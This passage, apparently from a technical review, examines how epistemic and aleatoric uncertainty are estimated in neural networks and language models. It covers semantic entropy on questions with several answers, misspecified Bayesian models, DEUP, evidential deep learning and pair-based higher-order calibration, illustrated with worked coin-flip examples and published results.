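If there is only one right answer, this error is the surprise of that answer under the model. When the entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, so the error must be large. When the entropy is low, the model is confident but may be wrong. Suppose it gives one answer 90% and another 10%. The error is 0.15 bits if the first answer is right and 3.32 bits if the second is. If the model's average surprise over the questions is 0.3 bits, at most 9% of them can have an error of 3.32 bits or more, so low entropy usually means a small error.

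When there are several right answers, the link no longer holds. A forecast of 0.5 for heads has no error for coin A, but if coin B is of the 90% kind, the same forecast has an error of 0.531 bits. Any score calculated from the forecast alone is the same in both cases, so no refinement of semantic entropy can distinguish the two cases.

Tomov and colleagues also show that an ensemble's mutual information can be misleading. If half of the members are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the average forecast has no error if the coin is fair. This is a weaker objection because the ensemble has neither the right theories nor the right weights. By the decomposition derived earlier, mutual information is the weighted average KL divergence between each theory and the average forecast, so it equals the expected error of that forecast if the truth is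 among the theories and the weights are right.

### Results on questions with several answers

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers. For two existing sets of questions, they counted how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and used a second model to check that the passages supported the answer. When the question asks for a princess in *Frozen*, this gives Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. The resulting sets are MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553. The comparison set was TriviaQA, whose questions have one answer each.

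They tested six models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. An estimator's score is the probability that it correctly identifies which of two questions the model has the larger error on, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
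| Small network that reads the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Mutual information was no better than guessing on MAQA\*. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many estimators ranked the errors backwards. A model with low entropy on such a question has usually missed some of the answers.

The definition of error makes these results look worse than they would to most users. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is never wrong, but its error by this measure is about 1.3 bits because it doesn't reproduce the Wikipedia frequencies. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data, though they found that different ways of counting gave similar distributions.

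In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) accept any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one asks for any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one lacks the details needed to answer it, so the right response is to ask for clarification. They tested 16 methods with five models and measured how much answer quality improved when the system rejected the most uncertain answers, on a scale from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection.

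| Questions | Range over 16 methods | Semantic entropy | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.448–0.644 | 0.589 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.262–0.429 | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous ones | 0.336–0.453 | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| All three versions | 0.308–0.426 | 0.425 | 0.319 |

Every method performed worse, but all stayed well above chance. The estimators are still somewhat useful for catching wrong answers when questions have several right ones, even though they are weak indicators of how well the model reproduces a distribution.

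### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

When a question is ambiguous, a system can generate several clarified versions and answer each one. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) treats disagreement between these answers as aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement normally counts as epistemic, but this method applies the entropy decomposition to readings of the question instead of theories. Suppose a user asks whether "the coin" will land heads and could equally mean either of two coins, whose chances of heads the model knows to be 0.9 and 0.1. The method attributes 0.531 bits to the ambiguity and counts the remaining 0.469 bits as epistemic, although they come entirely from chance.

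*From Answers to Interpretations* raises a different objection, that answers reflect gaps in the model's knowledge as well as the question's ambiguity. A model that lacks information about sports results may give random names for every version of the championship question, or decline to answer all of them. The paper measures uncertainty from the possible interpretations, before the model answers any of them, and reports better detection of ambiguity with much less computation. The method helps with questions that need clarifying, but not with clear questions that have several right answers.

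*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) supplies the missing information by combining uncertainty scores with a signal for whether the question is ambiguous. It reports that this predicts errors better for every model and uncertainty score tested. But the system needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not. Its best result, a score of 0.904 where guessing gives 0.5, was on TriviaQA, which Tomov and colleagues use as their example of questions without ambiguity.

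### The gradient-norm method

The impossibility result for semantic entropy applies only to scores calculated from the model's forecast. Grünefeld and colleagues also use the model's parameters, through the gradient. If $p$ is the probability the model gives an answer, $\theta^*$ its trained parameters and $g$ the gradient of $p$, then for nearby parameters $\theta$,

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g \cdot (\theta - \theta^*)$$

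If every parameter has the same posterior variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others, the variance of the forecast is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $g$. With two parameters, a gradient of $(0.3, 0.4)$ and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is $0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$. For longer answers, the method uses the average probability of the words.

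Assuming equal variances is crude, but estimating a separate variance for each parameter requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that substitute data can do more harm than good. They trained a small language model on messages from 20 online discussion groups, then calculated variances from messages on only one broad topic. The resulting uncertainty scores were too low on that topic. Across test messages, the equal-variance scores correlated more closely with scores calculated from all the training data (rank correlation 0.979) than the single-topic scores did (0.920 to 0.962).

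Nobody knows the value of $\sigma^2$, so the method sets it to 1. The epistemic scores can therefore rank questions, but they can't show what share of the uncertainty about a question is epistemic.

The method scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 0.5, and the methods it was compared with did worse on average. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the method is most useful when plausible answers conflict and less useful for recalling facts. That would explain why it was near chance on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy does well. Neither test varied ambiguity and ignorance separately, so the results don't show that the method's two estimates measure different things.

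### Bad estimates, bad tests or related quantities?

Some of the correlation in the image tests is real, because unclear pictures are also rare. The tests are also flawed, as the examples of the clerk who misreports flips and the model that prefers Elsa show. Neither explanation excuses semantic entropy, which can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty even in principle. It also can't detect when a model is consistently wrong. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, says most current methods share this weakness because they measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true.

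Ensembles can in principle separate the two uncertainties, so the quality of their members matters more. Tomov and colleagues tested an ensemble of only three members, which were models from different companies, not samples from one posterior.

Comparing an estimate with an exact calculation avoids most of the arguments about human labels and Wikipedia counts. Grünefeld and colleagues made a similar comparison on small artificial problems, and the agreement varied widely. On Young's simulated coins, the fully trained ensemble's estimate captured almost none of the true epistemic uncertainty, and a flawed test can't explain that result.

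## What happens when none of the theories considered is true?

More data can remove almost all of a forecaster's epistemic uncertainty and still leave the forecast wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecaster considers only two theories, that it lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 60% of the time, and starts by giving them equal weight.

Each head doubles the odds on the 60% theory, since 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. A head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7, so 100 flips with 50 heads bring the odds to $(8/7)^{50}$, or about 800 to 1. The KL divergence of each theory from the truth gives the same answer. In nats, the units that go with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the divergences per flip are

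$$D(\text{fair}\,\|\,30\%) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.087$$

$$D(\text{fair}\,\|\,60\%) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020$$

The 60% theory therefore gains about 0.067 nats per flip, or 6.7 nats over 100 flips, and $e^{6.7}$ is again about 800.

The table assumes that half of the flips land heads. The last column is the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth, which is the extra surprise per flip compared with someone who knows the coin is fair.

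| Flips | Weight on the 60% theory | Forecast of heads | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Actual error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.498 | 0.059 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.0003 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.600 | almost 0 | 0.029 |

After ten flips, the two wrong theories happen to average out to nearly the right forecast. Further data then makes the forecast worse while the measured epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero. The error is small, at 0.029 bits per flip, but it accumulates over many flips. If a disaster required ten tails in a row, this forecaster would underestimate its probability by a factor of about nine.

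(Real records vary. About one record of 100 flips in seven has 44 heads or fewer and favours the 30% theory instead. After 1,000 flips, fewer than one in 2,000 do.)

### Where the posterior ends up

The same thing happens with any set of theories. Take two theories $a$ and $b$, and let $P_0$ be the true process. After $n$ independent observations, the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(\text{data}\mid a)}{P(\text{data}\mid b)} \;\to\; D(P_0\,\|\,P_b) - D(P_0\,\|\,P_a)$$

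As data accumulate, the odds grow exponentially in favor of the theory with the smaller divergence from the true distribution. The prior contributes only a constant factor, which the data eventually outweigh. Because Bayes' rule compares theories only with each other, the posterior concentrates on the closest theory even if that theory predicts poorly.

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk (1966) with the first study of how the posterior behaves as data accumulate when none of the theories considered is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a much more general version of his result, in which the posterior concentrates near the theories that minimise the KL divergence from the truth. The usual condition for this is that the prior puts weight close to the best available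 theory, but Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which that is not enough.

If the two theories for the fair coin gave heads a 40% and a 60% chance, they would be equally far from the truth. The odds in favor of the 60% theory would drift at random, rising by a factor of 1.5 with each head and falling by the same factor with each tail. After 10,000 flips, there would be about a 91% chance that the forecaster was more than 99% sure of one theory. Which theory that was would depend on luck, and it could change later.

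### Misspecification and lack of data

Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, calls a Bayesian model misspecified when the support of its prior, roughly the set of theories that get some weight, leaves out the true one. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, use a similar definition for any learner, calling it misspecified when the predictors it can choose from don't include the best possible one. They divide epistemic uncertainty into *approximation uncertainty*, which comes from limited data and computation, and *model uncertainty*, or bias, which comes from the limits of the set of predictors.

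For the fair coin, approximation uncertainty is the gap between the current forecast and 0.6, the best forecast either theory offers. More flips close that gap. Model uncertainty is the gap between 0.6 and the true probability, 0.5, and more flips can't close it as long as the forecaster considers only these two theories. The spread of the posterior reflects only approximation uncertainty.

The division is less clear for neural networks. Even a network large enough to represent the truth may not learn it if training penalizes large parameters or stops early. Lahlou and colleagues point out that the range of functions a network can reach in practice also depends on its training data. New data in a region where the network is biased can therefore reduce the bias, so the bias is worth detecting.

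### Error that looks like noise

Misspecification can also distort the aleatoric estimate. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but the forecaster considers only theories in which the coin has a fixed bias. The posterior settles on a bias of 0.5. After 100 flips, the epistemic estimate is about 0.007 bits and the aleatoric estimate is almost 1 bit, so the coin looks like coin A, although anyone who notices the pattern can predict every flip.

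*Position*, which calls current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete", argues that this happens routinely in neural networks. When a network forecasts a number, training fits the variance it reports to the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. If the forecast is biased, the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

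where $\sigma^2$ is the true noise, $f$ the true mean and $\hat f$ the forecast. Suppose that taxi trips on some route take 20 minutes on average with a variance of 4, and every network in an ensemble forecasts 17. The networks report an aleatoric variance of 13, of which 9 is their own error, and an epistemic variance of 0 because they agree.

Bias can also make the aleatoric estimate too low. The forecaster who settles on the 60% theory reports 0.971 bits of noise for a fair coin, whose true noise is 1 bit, because that theory has no separate setting for noise.

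*Position* also argues that each method captures only some of the variation between the networks that could have resulted from training. A deep ensemble misses the variation due to the data, as Jain and Bates also found. To measure the full variation, *Position* used an artificial problem with one input, a complicated curve on the left and heavy noise on the right. It drew 20 new datasets, trained ten networks on each, and compared the variance of their forecasts with the estimates from eight standard methods. The table shows four of them.

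| Training examples | Actual variance of forecasts | Deep ensemble | Dropout | Markov chain Monte Carlo | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 2.131 | 4.211 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.378 | 0.487 |

The ensemble's estimate of the variance was about a sixth of the actual variance with 100 examples and a third with 500. Its average bias with 100 examples was 0.147, while the square root of its epistemic variance, which is in the same units, was only about 0.08. The paper also split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 parts to imitate fresh datasets. There, the ensemble's estimate was about 64% of the actual variance, similar to the share implied by Jain and Bates's figures.

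The paper advises treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This suits ensembles and dropout, but not the two methods on the right of the paper's table, whose estimates were far too high. The paper attributes these overestimates to the methods' failure to learn the underlying curve from so little data.

### Adding more theories

The obvious remedy is to consider more theories, with a prior that favours simple ones. A true theory overtakes the existing ones sooner if they predict badly. Suppose the theory that the coin is fair takes ten more bits to write down than the 60% theory, so it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. It gains 0.029 bits per flip on average, so it catches up after about 340 flips. For the alternating coin, a theory of strict alternation that is ten bits longer than the fair-coin theory gains one bit per flip, so it catches up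 after ten.

This works only if the larger set contains the true theory, or one close to it, and the search finds it. The designers of Scientist AI hope to prove limits on harm, but those limits also assume that the true theory has some prior weight.

### Keeping some weight for "none of these"

A forecaster could reserve, say, 1% of the weight for a *catch-all hypothesis* that every listed theory is false. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't specify one.

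We can supply a probability by assuming, for example, that the catch-all treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its weight is then only about 2% after 100 evenly split flips, but it overtakes the 60% theory after about 320 flips and then forecasts correctly. However, this catch-all is another theory, and it would fail on the alternating coin as the fixed biases did.

The alternative is to leave the catch-all's weight alone and report a range. If the listed theories give a 1% chance of harm and the catch-all has a weight of 5%, the overall chance lies between 0.95%, if no unlisted theory predicts harm, and 5.95%, if they all do. The range reflects what the listed theories might be missing, but the data never narrow it. An operator who blocks anything with an upper end above 5% will block everything, because the catch-all alone adds 5%.

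### Slower updating

*Tempered updating* raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so each observation counts for less. This delays the concentration on the wrong theory but does not prevent it. With a power of 0.1, 100 flips of the fair coin count as ten, and the forecast stays at 0.498. But 1,000 flips count as 100, and the forecast is 0.600 again.

Raising the likelihood to a power does better when the theories are wrong about how much information the data contain. Suppose a clerk writes down every flip twice, and the forecaster treats 100 real flips as 200 independent ones. The posterior over the coin's bias settles around the right value, but its standard deviation is 0.035 instead of 0.05, and a 95% interval contains the truth only about 83% of the time. A power of 0.5 corrects this exactly. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*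 (2022) reviews several replacements for the standard posterior, whose width is no longer right when the model is misspecified.

We can work out which power to use from the clerk's error, but in most real cases nobody knows the right power. Even whether to give each observation more or less weight is uncertain, since the neural networks that Wenzel and colleagues tested predicted better with a sharpened posterior, which gives each observation more weight.

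### Predicting the model's own error

Lahlou and colleagues start from the mistakes a model actually makes, not from disagreement between theories. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), has four steps:

1. Train the main model as usual.
2. Record its loss on examples that it was not trained on.
3. Train a second model, the *error predictor*, to forecast that loss for any input.
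4. Subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the epistemic estimate.

The remainder estimates the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the model does than the best possible predictor. Unlike the spread of a posterior, it includes bias.

The forecaster who has settled on 0.6 has an average surprise of 1.029 bits on new flips of the fair coin. Subtracting the true noise of 1 bit leaves 0.029 bits, which is the error in the first table. Distinguishing this error from zero would take about 400 new flips.

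This method's weak point is that it needs an accurate estimate of the noise to subtract. If we took the noise from the forecaster's own theory, 0.971 bits, the epistemic estimate would be 0.058 bits, twice the true error. Lahlou and colleagues suggest measuring the noise by repeating the same experiment several times, as biologists do, or setting it to zero if the process has none. If neither is possible, they use the predicted loss as a cautious upper limit on epistemic uncertainty. For coin A, that limit would be about 1 bit even for a forecaster who knows the coin is fair and so has no epistemic uncertainty about it.

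The error predictor must also learn from the main model's errors on examples outside its training data. When a system chooses its own data, each new example can serve as a test before the main model trains on it. Training then lowers the error on that example, so the error predictor needs information about what the main model has already trained on. Lahlou and colleagues give it extra inputs, such as the density of the training data near the example and the variance of a second model there. They found that the example alone was not enough.

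"Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" (DEUP) includes a test in which image classifiers trained on ten classes of small photographs were shown pictures of house numbers. To give DEUP's error predictor some experience of unfamiliar classes, the paper repeatedly trained on some classes and tested on the rest. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for dropout. DEUP and the ensemble tied at telling the unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones. The test ignored label noise, so it provides little evidence about how well DEUP separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

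DEUP also helped with search. On a ten-dimensional test function with many local peaks, a method guided by DEUP reached the highest point in all three runs, while a standard method using posterior variance got stuck.

### Checks against outside data

It takes less work to check whether the leading theory could plausibly have produced the fresh data. Under the 60% theory, 100 flips give 60 heads on average with a standard deviation of 4.9, and the chance of 50 or fewer is about 3%. With 1,000 flips, the chance of 500 or fewer is less than one in a billion. The check clearly shows that something is wrong, even though the posterior has almost no uncertainty left by then. *Position* recommends testing for bias separately in this way, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

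Finding that a theory fails a check doesn't provide a better one, and a pass applies only to the conditions tested. Checks are also weak at detecting errors about rare events. If the leading theory puts the chance of an accident at one in 1,000 per trial and the true chance is one in 100, there is still about a 37% chance of seeing no accidents in 100 trials.

### Revising the theories after a surprise

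Scientists who get a surprising result may look for a new theory. PiEvo, a system described in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026), automates this. Its theories are "principles", statements in ordinary language about how something works, such as which shape of tiny helix responds most strongly to twisted light. A language model proposes experiments that fit the leading principle, and PiEvo picks one by weighing each experiment's expected result against what it would reveal about which principle is right.

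After each experiment, PiEvo computes an anomaly score from the result $y$ and the leading principle's forecast, which has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$S = 1 - \exp\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2$ is the noise in the measurement. A result one standard deviation from the forecast scores 0.63, and a result two away scores 0.86. Scores above a threshold count as anomalies, and when enough anomalies accumulate, the language model proposes a new principle to explain them. The system then recalculates all the weights from the original prior and the whole history of results.

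For the fair coin, this would work only with batches of flips. Under the 60% theory, a single tail scores about 0.71 and a single head 0.56, so neither is very surprising, but 50 heads in a batch of 100 scores 0.87. If the language model then proposed that the coin is fair, and all three theories had equal prior weights, the new theory would have a weight of 0.88 after recalculation.

The recalculation uses the same data that prompted the new theory, so it can favour theories made to fit those data. A theory that listed the 100 results exactly would give them a probability of 1 and rank above every theory not made to fit them, unless the prior penalised its length.

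Pu and colleagues prove that PiEvo's posterior concentrates on the true principle, but the theorem assumes a "calibrated generator", so it depends on the language model's proposals. If the model never proposes the true principle, the posterior will settle on the best of those it did propose, as it did for the coin. PiEvo also can't directly calculate what a principle written as a sentence predicts. It estimates the likelihood with a statistical model whose inputs measure how similar the principle's text is to the text of a proposed experiment, which is a loose substitute for the principle's actual predictions.

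Pu and colleagues tested PiEvo on four design problems, in optics, drug molecules, superconductors and metal complexes, using 24 simulated trials for each. Its best designs averaged 91% or 93% of a reference value, depending on the language model, compared with 70% or 71% for the strongest rival, which used fixed principles. Much of that lead comes from the drug molecules, where PiEvo scored about 150%. On the other three problems, its lead averaged about 10 points with one language model and 5 with the other. These scores measure the quality of the best design found, so they don't show whether the principles PiEvo settled on were true.

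## Can a network be trained to report what it does not know?

A deep ensemble needs several networks to show that the data are consistent with several theories. *Evidential deep learning* tries to get the same information from one network, which returns a second-order distribution in a single pass. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the method to a 2018 paper by Sensoy and colleagues.

For a coin, the output is usually a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible biases with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and it gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, like the weights for the unknown coin. Updating it by Bayes' rule after 50 heads and 50 tails gives Beta(51, 51), a narrow hump around 0.5. Both curves give a forecast of 0.5, but the first has 0.279 bits of epistemic uncertainty and the second about 0.007. The output can therefore represent the difference, provided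 that training teaches the network which curve to return.

### One flip per coin

Suppose a network learns from photographs of coins, each with the result of one flip. In batch A every coin is fair. In batch B half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, and the photographs don't show which. An ideal network would return a distribution over the coin's probability of heads, with a single spike at 0.5 for batch A and two spikes, at 0.1 and 0.9, for batch B. But in both batches half the flips land heads, and each coin is flipped only once, so the two sets of training data have the same statistics and no loss function can teach the network to treat them differently.

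The loss that Sensoy and colleagues used shows what happens instead. Write $q$ for the distribution that the network returns, and let $y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The loss for one flip is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\big[2(p-y)^2\big] + \lambda\,D(q\,\|\,\text{flat})$$

The first term draws biases from $q$ and compares them with the result. The second is the KL divergence of $q$ from the flat distribution, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the engineers choose. If a fraction $\theta$ of the flips land heads, and $q$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the first term averages

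$$2\big[\theta(1-\theta) + (m-\theta)^2 + v\big]$$

The three parts are the noise in the flips, the error of the mean and the spread of $q$. Training can reduce the last two to zero, so without the loss's second term the best output is a spike at $\theta$. For batch B that is a spike at 0.5, with no epistemic uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that a spike minimises a wide class of such losses.

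Other versions of the method average over $q$ first and score only the resulting forecast. The loss then depends only on the mean $m$, so Beta(1, 1) and Beta(51, 51) get the same loss, and the width depends on incidental details of training. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks this way on the same 1,000 examples, the Beta distribution's two parameters varied greatly from run to run.

### A width that the engineers choose

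The second term is there to keep the width reasonable, but it also determines it. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that several losses that researchers had motivated in different ways all push the network towards one fixed target. For a coin, when the loss uses surprise (in nats) instead of squared error, the target is

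$$\text{Beta}\!\left(1 + \frac{\theta}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-\theta}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is exactly the posterior from a uniform prior over biases after $1/\lambda$ flips. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the network's epistemic uncertainty is 0.058 bits for both batches, as if it had seen ten flips, whether it trained on a thousand coins or a million. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 0.007 bits. The correct values are 0 bits for batch A and 0.531 bits for batch B.

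The squared-error version also has a fixed target, though no simple formula gives it. In tests on real images, Shen and colleagues found that the epistemic estimates stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The aleatoric estimates changed with $\lambda$, although $\lambda$ is unrelated to label noise.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, had already argued that such settings make the estimates largely arbitrary. Shen and colleagues report an error in that paper's proofs but reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Bengs et al. also point out that epistemic uncertainty, unlike noise, isn't a property of the data, so there is no true value to train towards.

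Jürgens and colleagues propose replacing the missing true value with a reference, the spread of forecasts from an ordinary network trained many times, each time on a freshly drawn dataset. In a simulation with 100 to 1,000 examples, the evidential networks' distributions differed substantially from this reference, most of all in a region with no training data, and changing $\lambda$ didn't remove the difference. They compare $\lambda$ to a budget that sets the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples in advance.

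Evidential networks can still be useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs, which only requires giving them higher scores than familiar ones. The networks often do this well, and Shen and colleagues recommend treating them as detectors of unfamiliar data. Their remedy is to train several networks on random subsets of the data and then train one network to reproduce the spread of the several networks' forecasts. This was among the best of the methods they tested, but it loses the computational saving of training only one network. It also can't help with batch B, where each of the several networks would learn to answer 0.5.

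Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2025 version of the approach in which Yoon and Kim use a more flexible family of second-order distributions. Such a family could represent the two spikes of batch B, which a single Beta curve can't, but the network would still need data that distinguish the batches.

### Two flips per coin

Now suppose that somebody flips each coin twice. Two heads come up in 25% of cases in batch A and 41% in batch B. A coin with bias $p$ lands heads twice with probability $p^2$, so the frequency of double heads across a batch is the average of $p^2$. Subtracting the square of the average bias leaves the variance:

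$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2$$

For batch B this is $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$, exactly the epistemic part of the variance decomposition for coin B, and for batch A it is zero. Longer runs give more information about the shape of the distribution, since the frequency of $k$ heads in a row is the average of $p^k$. The frequency of ten heads in a row is 0.001 in batch A and 0.17 in batch B.

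*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The scans that get this forecast may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bad break and half clearly not. One doctor's opinion per scan gives an even split in both cases. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

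### Training on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network to show what it does not know. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the network to predict the first, then the second after seeing the first. Somebody who knows the true probabilities gains nothing from seeing the first answer, so any improvement in the second forecast, which the paper calls cheating, is a sign of missing knowledge.

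If the network predicts pairs well, its forecast of heads for a coin from batch B is 0.5, and its forecast for the second flip after a head is 0.82. The epistemic variance follows from these two numbers:

$$0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16$$

For batch A, both forecasts are 0.5 and the variance is zero. The network doesn't have to produce a second-order distribution, and engineers can train it with the ordinary loss.

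The guarantee depends on *calibration*, which means that a forecast matches how often the outcome occurs among the cases given that forecast. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated for pairs exactly when its single forecasts and its epistemic variances are both calibrated. At least 95% of the true probabilities are then within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the forecast, where $V$ is the epistemic variance. This limit is 4.5 percentage points if $V$ is 0.0001. For batch B, it is wider than the range from 0 to 1 and therefore uninformative.

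A second guarantee covers answers that are simply impossible, such as a false statement from a model trained on true ones. Divide the network's forecast for an answer by its forecast for the same answer after seeing that answer once. Call the ratio $C$. The chance that the answer is impossible is at most $1 - C$. To see why, note that in terms of the true probabilities $p$,

$$C = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}$$

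and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this can't exceed the share of cases in which $p$ is above zero. For heads on the trick coin, which has two heads or two tails, the ratio is $0.5/1 = 0.5$, and heads is indeed impossible half the time. For a coin from batch B it is $0.5/0.82 = 0.61$, so the bound is 39%, although heads is never impossible there.

Johnson and colleagues tried this on a small language model that makes statements about the digits of π. Early digits came up often in training and later ones rarely. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the ratio for "That's an even number" was 0.53, close to the correct 0.5 for someone who knows nothing about the digit. False statements were generally slightly rarer than the bound allowed. Some malformed statements had ratios above 10,000, which a calibrated model could never produce, so the guarantee failed where the network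 predicted pairs badly.

In a second test, a model learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would sometimes produce a route across the patch. When the patch was hidden, rejecting any route with a ratio far from 1 left only routes that were safe wherever the patch was.

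### How the estimates compare

The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with more than 50 human labels each. The network had to predict the share of people who would choose each label. The table compares each method's average epistemic variance with its actual average squared error, on the ordinary task and a harder one with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each photograph. All the methods used the same labels, but the last three treated each pair of labels as two separate examples.

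| Method | Ordinary: estimate | Ordinary: actual | Harder: estimate | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair training, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair training, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

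The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, but its estimate didn't change. This failure is expected when networks underfit in the same way. Pair training avoids it because the second label provides outside evidence of the error.

Pairs can also check a model that was not trained on them. If a forecast is $\hat p$ and the true chance is $p$, the product of the two errors, $(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)$, averages $(p - \hat p)^2$ because the noise in the two flips is independent. The forecaster who predicted 0.6 for a fair coin would get an average product of 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error, without knowing how noisy the coin is. DEUP, which predicts a model's loss, needs a separate noise estimate to isolate this squared error. For questions with two answers, Johnson and colleagues use these products to build confidence intervals that hold for any model and any process, given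 a held-out set of pairs.

### Higher-order calibration

Two flips of each coin determine the variance of the bias but not its whole distribution. Suppose 36% of the coins in a batch are fair, 32% have two heads and 32% have two tails. The mean bias is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, as in batch B, so pairs of flips have the same distribution in both batches. But this batch has 0.64 bits of epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.531 in batch B. Telling the batches apart would take four flips of each coin, since four heads in a row come up in 34.3% of cases here and 32.8% in batch B.

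Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a series of standards. A network is *higher-order calibrated* if, across all the cases where it returns a given second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true noise over those cases, and its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from the forecast. These equalities require no assumption about the process that produced the data, so they hold even if the network is misspecified. The practical version, *$k$th-order calibration*, requires the network to match the frequencies of sets of $k$ labels. Ordinary calibration is the case $k = 1$, pair training aims at $k = 2$, and the gap to full higher-order calibration shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

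Their simplest method starts with a network trained on single labels:

1. Group the inputs by the network's forecast.
2. Collect $k$ independent labels for each of a sample of inputs from every group.
3. Return the list of label frequencies in a group as the second-order distribution for that group.

With small $k$, the raw frequencies are misleading. Two flips of a fair coin give a frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1, so a group of fair coins would appear to have half a bit of epistemic uncertainty. With 100 flips each, this falls to about 0.007 bits. In the variance decomposition, two labels are enough to correct the error exactly. For entropy, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a moderate $k$ suffices in principle, but the required accuracy rises steeply.

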